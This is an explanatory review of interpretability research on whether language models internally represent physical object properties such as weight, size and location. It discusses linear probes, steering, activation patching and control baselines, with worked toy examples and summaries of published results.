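# Do language models represent physical objects and their properties? Evidence from probes and sparse features

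## How a model's internal activity is read, and what "world model" means

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. If a user asks what happens to a brick that falls into a pond, the model will answer that it sinks. Bricks sink in many sentences of the training text, so a model that had learned only which words tend to follow which could give this answer. The model might instead compute an internal quantity that represents the brick's weight, and use that quantity again when the brick is on a balance or in a paper bag. It is often impossible to tell from replies alone which of these is happening, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers that a model computes while producing its output.

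Experts disagree about what such an examination will find, as Melanie Mitchell describes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained on text learns a compressed, usable representation of the world behind the text. Others, including the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, attribute the models' success to "approximate retrieval" from stored training data. Both accounts may be true of the same model. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that shallow word statistics and more structured mechanisms coexist inside a model, and that it is more useful to ask which of them the model relies on for a given task.

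### From text to activations

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023 that appears in many of these studies, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Each layer takes a token's running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

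The attention mechanism in each layer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the reverse. In "The brick fell into the pond", the activation at "pond" can therefore contain information about both objects, but the activation at "brick" contains nothing about the pond. The last token of an object's name is a natural place for an experimenter to look for the object's lasting properties, and a later token suits a search for what has happened to it.

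### Properties as directions

A single number in an activation seldom corresponds to a single property, since each one may take part in encoding dozens or hundreds of them. Most research assumes instead that a model encodes a property as a direction, meaning a fixed vector in the space of activations. How far an activation extends along the direction then indicates the property. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write this as

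h = α·d + η

where h is the activation, d is the direction for a property such as heaviness, α is the amount of it in this context, and η is everything else the activation encodes.

Saurez and colleagues attribute this simple form of storage in a deep, highly non-linear network to how the network is built. Layers add their results to the residual stream, and much of what later reads the stream does so by matrix multiplication, which can only pick up information that lies along consistent directions. To check this explanation, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its usual output step with a non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear classifier on the same activations reached only about 20%, except in training runs where the model happened to settle on a regular circular layout.

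The assumption has known exceptions even in ordinary models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a spiral. One study found no linear representation of relations between things that rarely appear together in training text, such as a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a stated model, layer, property and set of inputs. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that distance along a direction may follow the degree of a graded property such as weight, while for other features it reflects how prominent the text makes the thing.

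### Finding a direction: a worked example

The commonest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects objects whose weight is known, records the model's activation for each, and fits the formula

prediction = w·h + b

Here w·h means multiplying the matching numbers in w and h and adding up the results, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure chooses w and b to make the errors on the labelled examples small. The researcher then scores the probe on examples that were not used in the fit. The sign of the prediction gives the answer for a yes-or-no property, while for a quantity such as mass in kilograms the prediction is the estimate.

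A simpler method, the difference of means, subtracts the model's average activations for light objects from its average activations for heavy objects. Suppose a model's activations consisted of only three numbers, and four objects produced the invented values below.

| Object | Label | Activation h | v·h | v·h − 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anvil | heavy | (5, 3, 2) | 17 | 7.5 |
| brick | heavy | (1, 1, 4) | 11 | 1.5 |
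| sponge | light | (0, 2, 3) | 8 | −1.5 |
| feather | light | (2, 0, −1) | 2 | −7.5 |

No single number separates the heavy objects from the light ones. The brick has a lower first number than the feather and a lower second number than the sponge, and the anvil has a lower third number than the sponge. The heavy objects average (3, 2, 3) and the light ones (1, 1, 1), and subtracting the second average from the first gives the "heavy" direction, v = (2, 1, 2). Along v, the heavy average scores 14 and the light average scores 5. The midpoint is 9.5, so setting b to −9.5 gives a probe that classifies all four objects correctly.

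New objects are a harder test of the probe. A cork with activation (1, 1, 0) scores −6.5, so the probe correctly labels it light. A beach ball with activation (4, 2, 1) scores 2.5, so the probe wrongly labels it heavy. In this invented case, the heavy training objects were also larger, so the direction partly tracks size as well as weight. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may be contaminated by whatever else varied with the target.

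The direction a probe finds also depends on how the probe is fitted. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used true and false statements to compare the difference of means with logistic regression, a standard way to fit a yes-or-no probe. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel interference from other features that overlap with the target. The difference of means does not, but it classified the statements about as well and found directions with more influence on the model's output. Two probes with similar accuracy can therefore find different directions, and we can't tell from their accuracy which direction the model relies on.

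### Changing the activations

To learn what a model relies on, researchers alter an activation while the model runs and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αv

with α, as *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) puts it, controlling the strength of the intervention. Adding v once to the sponge's activation gives (2, 3, 5), and the probe's score jumps from −1.5 to 7.5, the same as the anvil's. That jump is mere arithmetic, because adding v has to raise the score along v. The evidence lies in the next word. Given the text "On the balance, the pan with the sponge goes", the model should now assign more probability to "down" and less to "up". (A balance makes a cleaner test than a pond, since floating depends on weight relative to volume.) It should also go on giving the same answer about the sponge's colour. If that changes as well, v carries more than weight.

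Steering vectors can be computed from different amounts of data. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one common method that subtracts one prompt's activations from another's, and another that averages the differences over many pairs of prompts. In the example, subtracting the sponge from the brick gives (1, −1, 1), quite far from (2, 1, 2), because the result includes every difference between the two objects.

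Activation patching does not require a direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, such as "On the balance, the pan with the brick goes", and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the same prompt with "sponge" in place of "brick", but at one token and one layer replaces the sponge's activation (0, 2, 3) with the brick's (1, 1, 4). If the output moves from "up" to "down", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference. Repeating the swap at every layer and token maps where the relevant information is. Marks and Tegmark made such a map for Llama-2-13B by patching from a prompt that places Toronto in Canada into one that places Chicago there. Swaps at three places shifted the model's output between "TRUE" and "FALSE": the city's name, the end of the sentence,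 and just before the answer.

Patching the brick's activation into the sponge's run tests whether it is enough to produce "down", while patching the sponge's activation into the brick's run tests whether the brick's activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the answer, disabling one may change nothing, and some models have backup components that partly take over when another is disabled. Patching also tests only the differences between the two prompts, and a brick differs from a sponge in hardness and colour as well as weight.

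Swapping less of the activation reduces this last problem. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, swap only the part that lies along one candidate direction. In the example, this moves the sponge to about (0.67, 2.33, 3.67), which gives it the brick's score of 11 and leaves the part at right angles to v unchanged.

### Three kinds of world model

The phrase "world model" has several uses. Quanta Magazine likens a world model to "a computational snow globe", a miniature of reality that an AI system can consult before it acts. In robotics and reinforcement learning, the term usually means a component that predicts how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions, as the survey *World Models* (2026) defines it. Engineers often build that component deliberately and know where it is, but nobody builds one into a language model, so researchers have to find out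 whether training has produced one.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose that a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its activations onto a simplified description of the world that produced its input. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the description from the raw input, and "emergent" only if none recovers it from the output. It is "causal" if it affects the output in the way the description predicts, and "local" if it operates for only some kinds of input. The "learned" condition is harder to meet than it looks, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of geography. The definition covers only the state of the world, and Li and colleagues leave the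 effects of actions to later work.

For physical objects, the idea can be usefully divided further into stored properties, situation state and physical rules, which is close to Beckmann and Queloz's distinction between static facts, changing states and unifying principles. Stored properties are lasting facts about a kind of thing, such as the fact that bricks are heavier than sponges. Situation state is how things stand in the current text, such as which box holds the apple. Andreas's *Language Models as World Models* illustrates situation state with an old story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny objects that he already has one. A reader can learn that Jack owns a top only from the story, not from general knowledge about tops. Physical rules are regularities that govern what can happen, such as the rule that fire does not chill a drink.

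Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. A model could store how much bricks weigh and still lose track of where a brick was moved two sentences earlier. It could also track the brick from box to box without representing any general rule about what happens when boxes break.

### Three questions for every case

A property is **decodable** if a probe can read it from the activations. This standard is easy to meet. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows in a simulation that a linear probe can recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly even from an untrained network with random weights, once the network has about a hundred units. Probing studies therefore need controls that show how much of a probe's score comes from the model's training.

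**Is it causally used?** Emneby and colleagues found a case where the answers to this question and the previous one differ. They recorded activations from Llama-2-7B for 8,000 prompts about when a named person was born, and fitted probes for the birth year. An ordinary least-squares probe had the smallest error, 0.07 on a scale where the birth years have a variance of 1. A probe with a penalty on large weights, tuned to make interventions work well, had an error of 0.25. The team then swapped the activations' components along each probe's direction between pairs of people, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to that of the second person. The error was 13.7 with the least-squares direction, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the penalised direction.

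This happens because an unpenalised fit can put very large weights on directions in which activations hardly vary, if those directions correlate even slightly with the target. Some of the least-squares probe's apparent accuracy may be overfitting, since the team scored it on the same prompts they used to fit it. But the gap also appeared in a toy model for which the team enumerated every input sequence up to length eight, so sampling noise cannot be the cause there.

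**Does it hold for new objects and wordings?** The probe in the invented example failed this test on the beach ball. Kutluozen and colleagues, who work on vision models, train a probe on pictures in one visual style and test it on pictures in another. For text, a probe could be trained on household objects and tested on vehicles, or tested on a description of the brick that doesn't name it. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because very wide random networks did nearly as well as trained ones on this test in the simulation. Wording can matter as much as subject. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" along the opposite one, so a probe fitted to the first kind would tend to get the second kind backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both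 kinds separated along a common direction.

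## Stored facts about things: size, weight, temperature and location

Stored facts about objects are the easiest knowledge to look for because they do not depend on the surrounding text. A researcher can give a model an object's name and compare the model's activations with a reference list of weights, sizes or map coordinates.

An early study, *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019), tested BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in missing words. It used 514 everyday objects and 50 properties, such as being squishy, expensive or an animal. Crowd workers judged each of the 25,700 combinations three times. The team then trained classifiers on 411 of the objects and tested them on the other 103. BERT reached an F1 score of 0.74 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect), while random guessing reached 0.26.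 GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near it, reached 0.63, so much of this knowledge was available without a model that reads sentences. The team also adjusted all of BERT's weights during training, so its score doesn't measure only what BERT had already stored.

A second task tested whether BERT could infer an object's properties from what people do with it. For example, people shatter rigid things and plug in things that use electricity. Given only an action and a property, BERT had to decide whether they go together, and its F1 score fell to 0.37. A human expert scored only slightly higher, 0.40, when all judgements counted equally. When each property counted equally, though, the expert scored 0.67 and BERT 0.25.

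BERT did best on functional properties, such as being used for cooking. It did worst, and least consistently, on perceptual ones, such as being smooth. Forbes and colleagues suggest this is because verbs are tied directly to function, whereas people can see or feel almost anything. They also found that BERT did no better on common words than on rare ones, and took this as a sign that only new designs, not more data, would help. That argument is weak because they compared words within one model, not models trained on different amounts of text.

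### Yes-or-no properties in newer models

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B without changing their weights. The objects came from WordNet, a database that organizes concepts into categories and subcategories. Three domains were physical (animals, plants and food) and two were abstract (events and cognition). For each domain, GPT-4o listed attributes, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", and labelled each object with the ones that apply.

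Xiong averaged each model's final-layer activations over the tokens of an object's name and over its synonyms, so that "German shepherd" and "Alsatian" contribute to one vector. The direction for an attribute is then

d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of the objects with and without the attribute. This starts from the difference of means. The matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how the vectors vary within each group, and inverting their sum reduces the weight of directions along which objects with the same label already differ a lot. The small constant λ keeps the inversion stable. The threshold is again the midpoint between the two groups' average scores.

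These directions recovered the labels with F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.83 in the physical domains and 0.70 to 0.75 in the abstract ones. Random directions scored about 0.45 to 0.50. Among Llama-3 models from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger models did only modestly better in the physical domains, and most of the improvement was in the abstract ones.

The "lattice" in the title builds concepts from attributes. Each attribute's threshold divides the space of activations in two, and a concept is the region that passes the thresholds for all its attributes. If "bird" is the region for things that fly, have feathers and lay eggs, then adding "can hunt" gives a smaller region inside it that includes eagles. Xiong used the attribute scores to predict which concepts are types of others, and reached an F1 score of 0.77 for animals in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.57 for plants in Mistral-7B.

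Xiong proves that any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces a lattice, so the evidence about language models lies in how well the table matches the labels and WordNet. The labels came from another language model, so a mistake that both models share would count as a success. Attributes also occur together in nature. The directions for "swim in water" and "live in the sea" lie close together, and a probe for either could work largely by detecting aquatic animals. The study shows that the attributes can be decoded, but Xiong did not intervene on the models to test whether they use this information.

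### How heavy, how hot, how hard

Sorting objects into heavy and light requires much less information than estimating their weights. In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) tested whether embeddings contain enough information for the estimates. They inserted each object's name into the sentence "The X is heavy" and trained a linear probe to place the object in one of 12 weight classes, spaced so that the probe was in effect predicting the weight's order of magnitude. The reference weights came from a collection of measurements that appear with each noun on the web.

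The best probe, on an early language model called ELMo, chose the right class for 36% of objects. Probes on BERT and static vectors scored 33% and 26%, and always choosing the most common class scored 15%. A perfect score was impossible because many nouns have no single weight ("crane" may be a bird or a machine), and Zhang and colleagues estimated a loose upper bound of 54%. When they restricted the objects to animals, ELMo's accuracy rose to 43%, but the baseline also rose, to 30%.

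They also used regression probes to predict which of two things is bigger or heavier, and compared the predictions with human judgements. The static vectors scored 74% and BERT 71%. A version of BERT trained on text with all numbers in scientific notation scored 76%, which suggests that models learn the scale of objects partly from the numbers that appear near their names.

Other researchers have tested what models say about such properties, without looking inside. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, built three sets of comparisons, in which the two items always differ by enough for a person to notice:

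- **Mass:** 654 pairs of household objects whose weights differ by more than a pound. The lightest object is a red Lego brick (0.026 pounds) and the heaviest a drill (2.664 pounds).
- **Temperature:** 422 pairs from a Wikipedia list, such as ice and water vapour, at least 10°C apart.
- **Hardness:** 1,016 pairs of materials, such as talc and titanium, ranked by the Mohs scale of scratch resistance.

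To test OPT, a family of text-only models from Meta, the team wrote each comparison in two opposite forms, such as "A coin is smaller than a table" and "A coin is larger than a table". They took whichever form the model gave the higher probability as its answer. They also tested CLIP and BLIP, which learn from images paired with captions, but gave them only text. For CLIP, they compared the vectors for "a photo of a coin" and "a photo of a table" with the vector for "a photo of a small object", and counted the object with the closer vector as the smaller one.

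| Model | Mass | Temperature | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 50.1% | 50.9% | 53.0% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 50.1% | 51.9% | 52.4% |
| OPT, 175 billion | 50.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 73.2% | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| BLIP | 83.9% | 75.0% | 56.9% |

Even the largest OPT model did no better than guessing (50%) at telling which object is heavier. The same model chose the right material for an object 85% of the time, probably because phrases like "wooden guitar" are common in text. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn about weight and heat mainly from images. To check that differences in training text did not explain the result, they trained small models from scratch on the same captions. The text-only GPT model scored 50.0% on mass, while the CLIP model, which also received the pictures, scored 67.5%.

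The comparison is not quite fair, because the CLIP scores come from comparing internal vectors, using whichever adjectives worked best, while the OPT scores depend on the probability of whole sentences. The smallest OPT model scored 50.00% on mass with every wording of the prompt. A model would get that score on a balanced set if it always gave the same adjective the higher probability, whatever the objects. If that is what happened, the test measured how common the words "heavier" and "lighter" are, and a probe might still have found information about the objects' weights inside the model. OPT also dates from 2022, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can answer.

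Few studies appear to have directly probed more recent text-only models for size or mass. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) did so for size in *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* They used 256 concrete words, half for things that people rate as big, such as a spaceship, and half for small things, such as dust. They gave each word to the model and trained a separate probe on every attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention in a layer). Accuracy on these words in text-only models ranged from 51% in Mistral-7B to 75% in Qwen-7B.

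The probes did better on a second measure, the probability that a probe gives a big thing a higher score than a small one. This was between 0.76 and 0.85 in the same models. In Llama-3-8B it was 0.85, although accuracy was only 59%. The probes may have ordered the words fairly well but put the dividing line between big and small in the wrong place.

Yao and colleagues argue that training on images improves the representation of size. Accuracy on concrete words rose in six of the seven pairs of models they compared, but the ordering measure fell in three. Simple representations can also be enough to recover ratings of this kind. Barenholtz (2026) points out in *World Properties without World Models* that earlier researchers had recovered human ratings of size, danger and temperature from static word vectors.

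The most direct recent work on mass, *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), describes probes for mass, size and other properties in seven models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The probes were tested on objects that were not in their training data. Because these models receive pictures of the object, the results provide little evidence about what a model can learn from text alone.

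### Where places are

Much stronger evidence exists for location, which has the advantage that exact coordinates are easy to obtain for tens of thousands of places. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected 39,585 names of cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world. They ran each name through the Llama-2 models, recorded the activation at the name's last token, and fitted a linear probe with a penalty on large weights to predict latitude and longitude. They scored the probes on places left out of the fit, with the measure

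R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

| Places | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Non-linear probes did hardly any better, which supports the idea that the coordinates lie along directions. The information built up over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Prompts that asked for the place's latitude and longitude gave almost the same results as prompts containing only the name. The model therefore computes something about location whenever the name appears, perhaps because later text might depend on it. Putting ten random tokens before the name, however, lowered the scores.

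A probe can score highly even if the model has no internal map, as Gurnee and Tegmark explain. Suppose the activations contained only a separate direction for each country. A probe could learn to add about 47 degrees of latitude for France and about 0 for Kenya, and would then put every French town at the centre of France. Its R² for the world would be high, but the model would represent only which country a place is in. The probe would have learned where each country is from its training labels.

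To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data, then used the probe to locate places there. The error for each place is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. Random predictions would give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a country was left out, and from 0.26 to 0.43, not far from chance, when a New York borough was left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into degrees. They accept that the model might instead combine yes-or-no features for regions that cross national borders.

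Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to static word vectors for the same places and reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Most of the language models' advantage came from assigning places to the right country. Neither kind of representation was good at ordering places within a country.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity follows a place's location or an event's date. They fixed the activity of one "time neuron" in Llama-2-7B at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a song, film or book was written, and this changed the decade it predicted. This shows that the model can use such a neuron for dates, but it is not evidence about location.

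### Changing the stored number

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested more thoroughly whether a model's representations of numeric properties causally affect its output. The properties included the elevation, latitude, longitude and population of places, and people's years of birth and death. For each property, they chose 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model about each one, with questions such as "How high is Sondrio?" They recorded the activation at the last token of the name, about a third of the way through the layers, and trained a probe to predict the model's numeric answer from it. They used the model's answer as the target, whether or not it was true, because they wanted to know what determines the model's output.

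They found the relevant directions with partial least-squares regression. The method's first direction is proportional to

Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(hᵢ − h̄)

where hᵢ is the activation for item i, yᵢ is the model's answer, and h̄ and ȳ are the averages. Each item pulls the direction towards its own activation, or away from it, and the pull is stronger the further its number is from the average. For a yes-or-no property with equally many examples on each side, this is simply the difference of means: with +1 for the anvil and the brick and −1 for the sponge and the feather, the earlier example gives (4, 2, 4), which points the same way as (2, 1, 2). The method then removes what the first direction has captured and repeats the calculation to find a second direction, and so on.

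In Llama-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, seven directions were enough to predict the stated birth year with an R² of 0.91. The best R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, which reached 0.43. When the team shuffled the answers among the items as a control, the method found nothing predictive.

To test whether these directions affect the model's answers, they took 100 new items for each property and added a multiple of one direction to the activations, over five layers and up to four tokens around the name. They increased the multiple in 80 steps from strongly negative to strongly positive. Without this change, Llama-2-13B correctly gave the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Moving the activations along the fifth birth-year direction the method had found changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. Moving them the opposite way changed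 it to 1882 and then 1880. The first direction correlated more closely with birth years but produced less orderly changes, including a jump back to 1619.

The model's answers changed in a consistent direction, but not in proportion to the steps. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the unmodified model answered 40,000. One small step raised this to 10 million, and further steps raised it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. The last two are roughly the populations of China and the world, and both numbers probably appear often in the model's training text.

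Heinzerling and Inui summarised the effects with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the stated number rises whenever the multiple does. It averaged 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was among the easiest properties to change, although it was the hardest to decode. Longitude was hard to change despite being easy to decode.

The side effects may explain part of this. When the team moved activations along the direction for one property, the model's answers about other properties often changed too. The average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others in Llama-2-7B, and 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Some overlap is reasonable, since a person born later will usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui also suggest that the models, especially the smaller one, share some general directions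 for small and large numbers. Moving activations along such a direction would raise a town's stated elevation even if the model stored nothing specific about height. Moving them along a "heavier" direction might also make the model describe an object as older, taller and more expensive.

### Using a stored number in a comparison

A model that relies on stored quantities should also use them when the question does not ask for a number. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, gave Llama-3-8B questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and added a multiple of the first partial least-squares direction to the activation at the second name. For years of birth and death, this changed the yes-or-no answer much more often than adding a random direction did, though only in about the first half of the layers. Results for birth years were similar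 in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The measure counts every changed answer, including changes opposite to the expected one, so these results show that the direction affects the comparison but not that the model compares years correctly.

Latitude, the only physical property in the study, gave a different result. Probes predicted it well, with an R² above 0.8, and the study used only places whose latitude Llama-3-8B had stated correctly. Even with the best prompt, the model correctly chose which of two places has the higher latitude only 56% of the time. Intervening on the latitude direction changed its answers little more than intervening on a random direction. There was little sign that the model used the latitudes it could state to compare places.

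Even where comparisons succeed, the model may not put both quantities on one scale. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examines questions such as whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m. Accuracy fell when the two quantities were close, and the differences between the written numbers and between the units explained the models' preferences better than the exact lengths did. Those lengths were printed in the prompt, so the finding may not carry over to weights or sizes that a model has to recall. It is still a reason to test close pairs as well as obvious ones, because knowing only that anvils are heavy is enough to compare an anvil with a feather but not with a sledgehammer.

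## What a successful probe leaves open

A high probe score leaves open whether the knowledge of the property came from the model or from the probe's training. Researchers train the probe on hundreds of examples labeled with the right answer, and the probe may learn a rule from them, such as that things with engines are heavy. A high score also leaves open whether the model uses the information, as the results for latitude in Llama-3-8B illustrate.

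### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read the activations of ELMo and labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they made up a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these labels from its training text, so a probe can do well only by recognising individual words and memorising a label for each. The gap between the scores is the probe's selectivity:

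selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real labels, but the larger one could have learned nearly any labelling, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points.

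Selectivity is a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks do not resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the model's activations, not only on the probe's capacity to memorise.

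Memorisation also affects some probes more than others. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) compared a probe's accuracy on words that did and did not appear in its training data. With static word vectors and 50 training sentences, a linear probe scored 98.5% on words it was trained on and 74.3% on new ones. For activations that vary with the sentence, the difference never exceeded five percentage points.

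In many studies of objects, each name appears only once and the test objects are all new. No probe can predict random labels for new objects, so control accuracy falls to chance, and selectivity measures only how far the probe's accuracy exceeds chance. A probe can exceed chance by a wide margin without detecting the property itself.

### A 90% score that means little

Suppose a probe for "heavy" has learned only to detect machines, and it is tested on 200 new objects, half of them heavy.

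| Test objects | Number | Probe's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy machines (tractor, oven) | 90 | heavy | 90 |
| Light machines (wristwatch, hair dryer) | 10 | heavy | 0 |
| Other heavy things (anvil, paving slab) | 10 | light | 0 |
| Other light things (cup, scarf) | 90 | light | 90 |

The probe gets 180 of 200 objects right, or 90%, but it is wrong about all 20 objects whose weight is unusual for their kind. Its selectivity would still look excellent at 40 points, because it would score about 50% on a control task with random labels.

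The researcher can expose the problem with a control that preserves the suspected shortcut, shuffling the true labels among the machines and, separately, among the other objects. Ninety of the 100 machines are still labeled heavy, but those 90 are now chosen at random. A probe trained on these labels still learns to label machines heavy, so it also scores 90%. The original probe's selectivity is therefore zero.

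*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this kind of control to probes that predict from a model's activations whether it will succeed at a task. A probe could do well simply because success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, so the controls used labels shuffled within each position. In the main layers, all 50 probes beat their controls. The average margin was 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

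### Predicting the labels without the model

Another check is to compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the words of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms both this kind of classifier and a baseline that always chooses the most common label.

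Some probes fail this test. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), a classifier based on word counts predicted the strength of the evidence for a medical claim better than the probes did, with a score of 78.9. Adding the models' internal states to the word counts did not improve the predictions for any of 22 models. But the result depends on the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts came close to a method based on activations at detecting toxic text (0.90 against 0.95), but not at detecting sentiment (0.83 against 0.97), where context can reverse a word's meaning, as in "not bad".

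Word counts are useless as a baseline for a list of object names, because a classifier trained on them has no information about a name that wasn't in its training data, such as "anvil". Static word vectors make a fairer comparison. *Semantic projection* (2018) describes how to recover human judgements of size from these vectors without training a probe, by drawing a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "big" and measuring where each animal's vector falls along it. Static vectors would probably match the invented probe too, since the names of machines tend to occur near words such as "motor".

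For places, Barenholtz also tried a stronger baseline than the averaged word vectors described earlier. It gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, so towns with the same name don't share a vector. These vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.79, which matches the result for the language model Pythia-2.8B and is 0.11 lower than the result for Llama-2-7B, another language model. Barenholtz also looked for words whose vectors track a place's position, and found that British spellings such as "organising" were closer to the names of eastern places. This suggests how a probe could estimate longitude from word associations, without the vectors encoding a map.

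Llama-2-7B was still much more precise. Half of its predictions fell within about 760 km of the right place, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors, even though each of those vectors had the advantage of being specific to the place the name referred to. When static vectors tie with a language model on a probe's score, that score cannot show whether the model has a map, and Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack one.

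### Holding out whole kinds of object

The hypothetical probe, which labels machines heavy and everything else light, would also fail on animals. It would label every animal light and score 50% on an equal mix of heavy and light species. A random split of the data seldom reveals this kind of failure, because it puts similar items in both the training and test sets.

Training and test data can overlap through words that differ only by a capital letter. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes probes that sorted the vocabulary of Pythia-160M into categories. For 37% of the positive test tokens, the training data contained another form of the same word. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841, and one category fell to chance. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which uses questions about scientists, a small neural network applied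 to Llama's activations scored 0.904 when the questions were split at random, but 0.765 when all questions about a person were kept on the same side. A different method on the same model lost only 0.009, so the size of the drop depends on the probe.

*Not All Splits Are Equal* (Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test for physical objects. The team trained linear probes for 211 attributes, such as having four legs, on pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. With a random split between training and test data, probes on the image model SigLIP scored 45 F1 points above guessing. When the team held out whole categories, such as all containers, the score fell to 32.1. A probe for four legs that is trained on dogs and horses may learn to detect mammals, which would not help it recognize that a chair has four legs.

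These were image models, so the drop may be larger or smaller for text models. The test is also harsh, because some attributes belong mainly to one category, and holding that category out removes most of the examples a probe could learn from. With objects grouped instead into smaller clusters of similar pictures, SigLIP scored 39.9.

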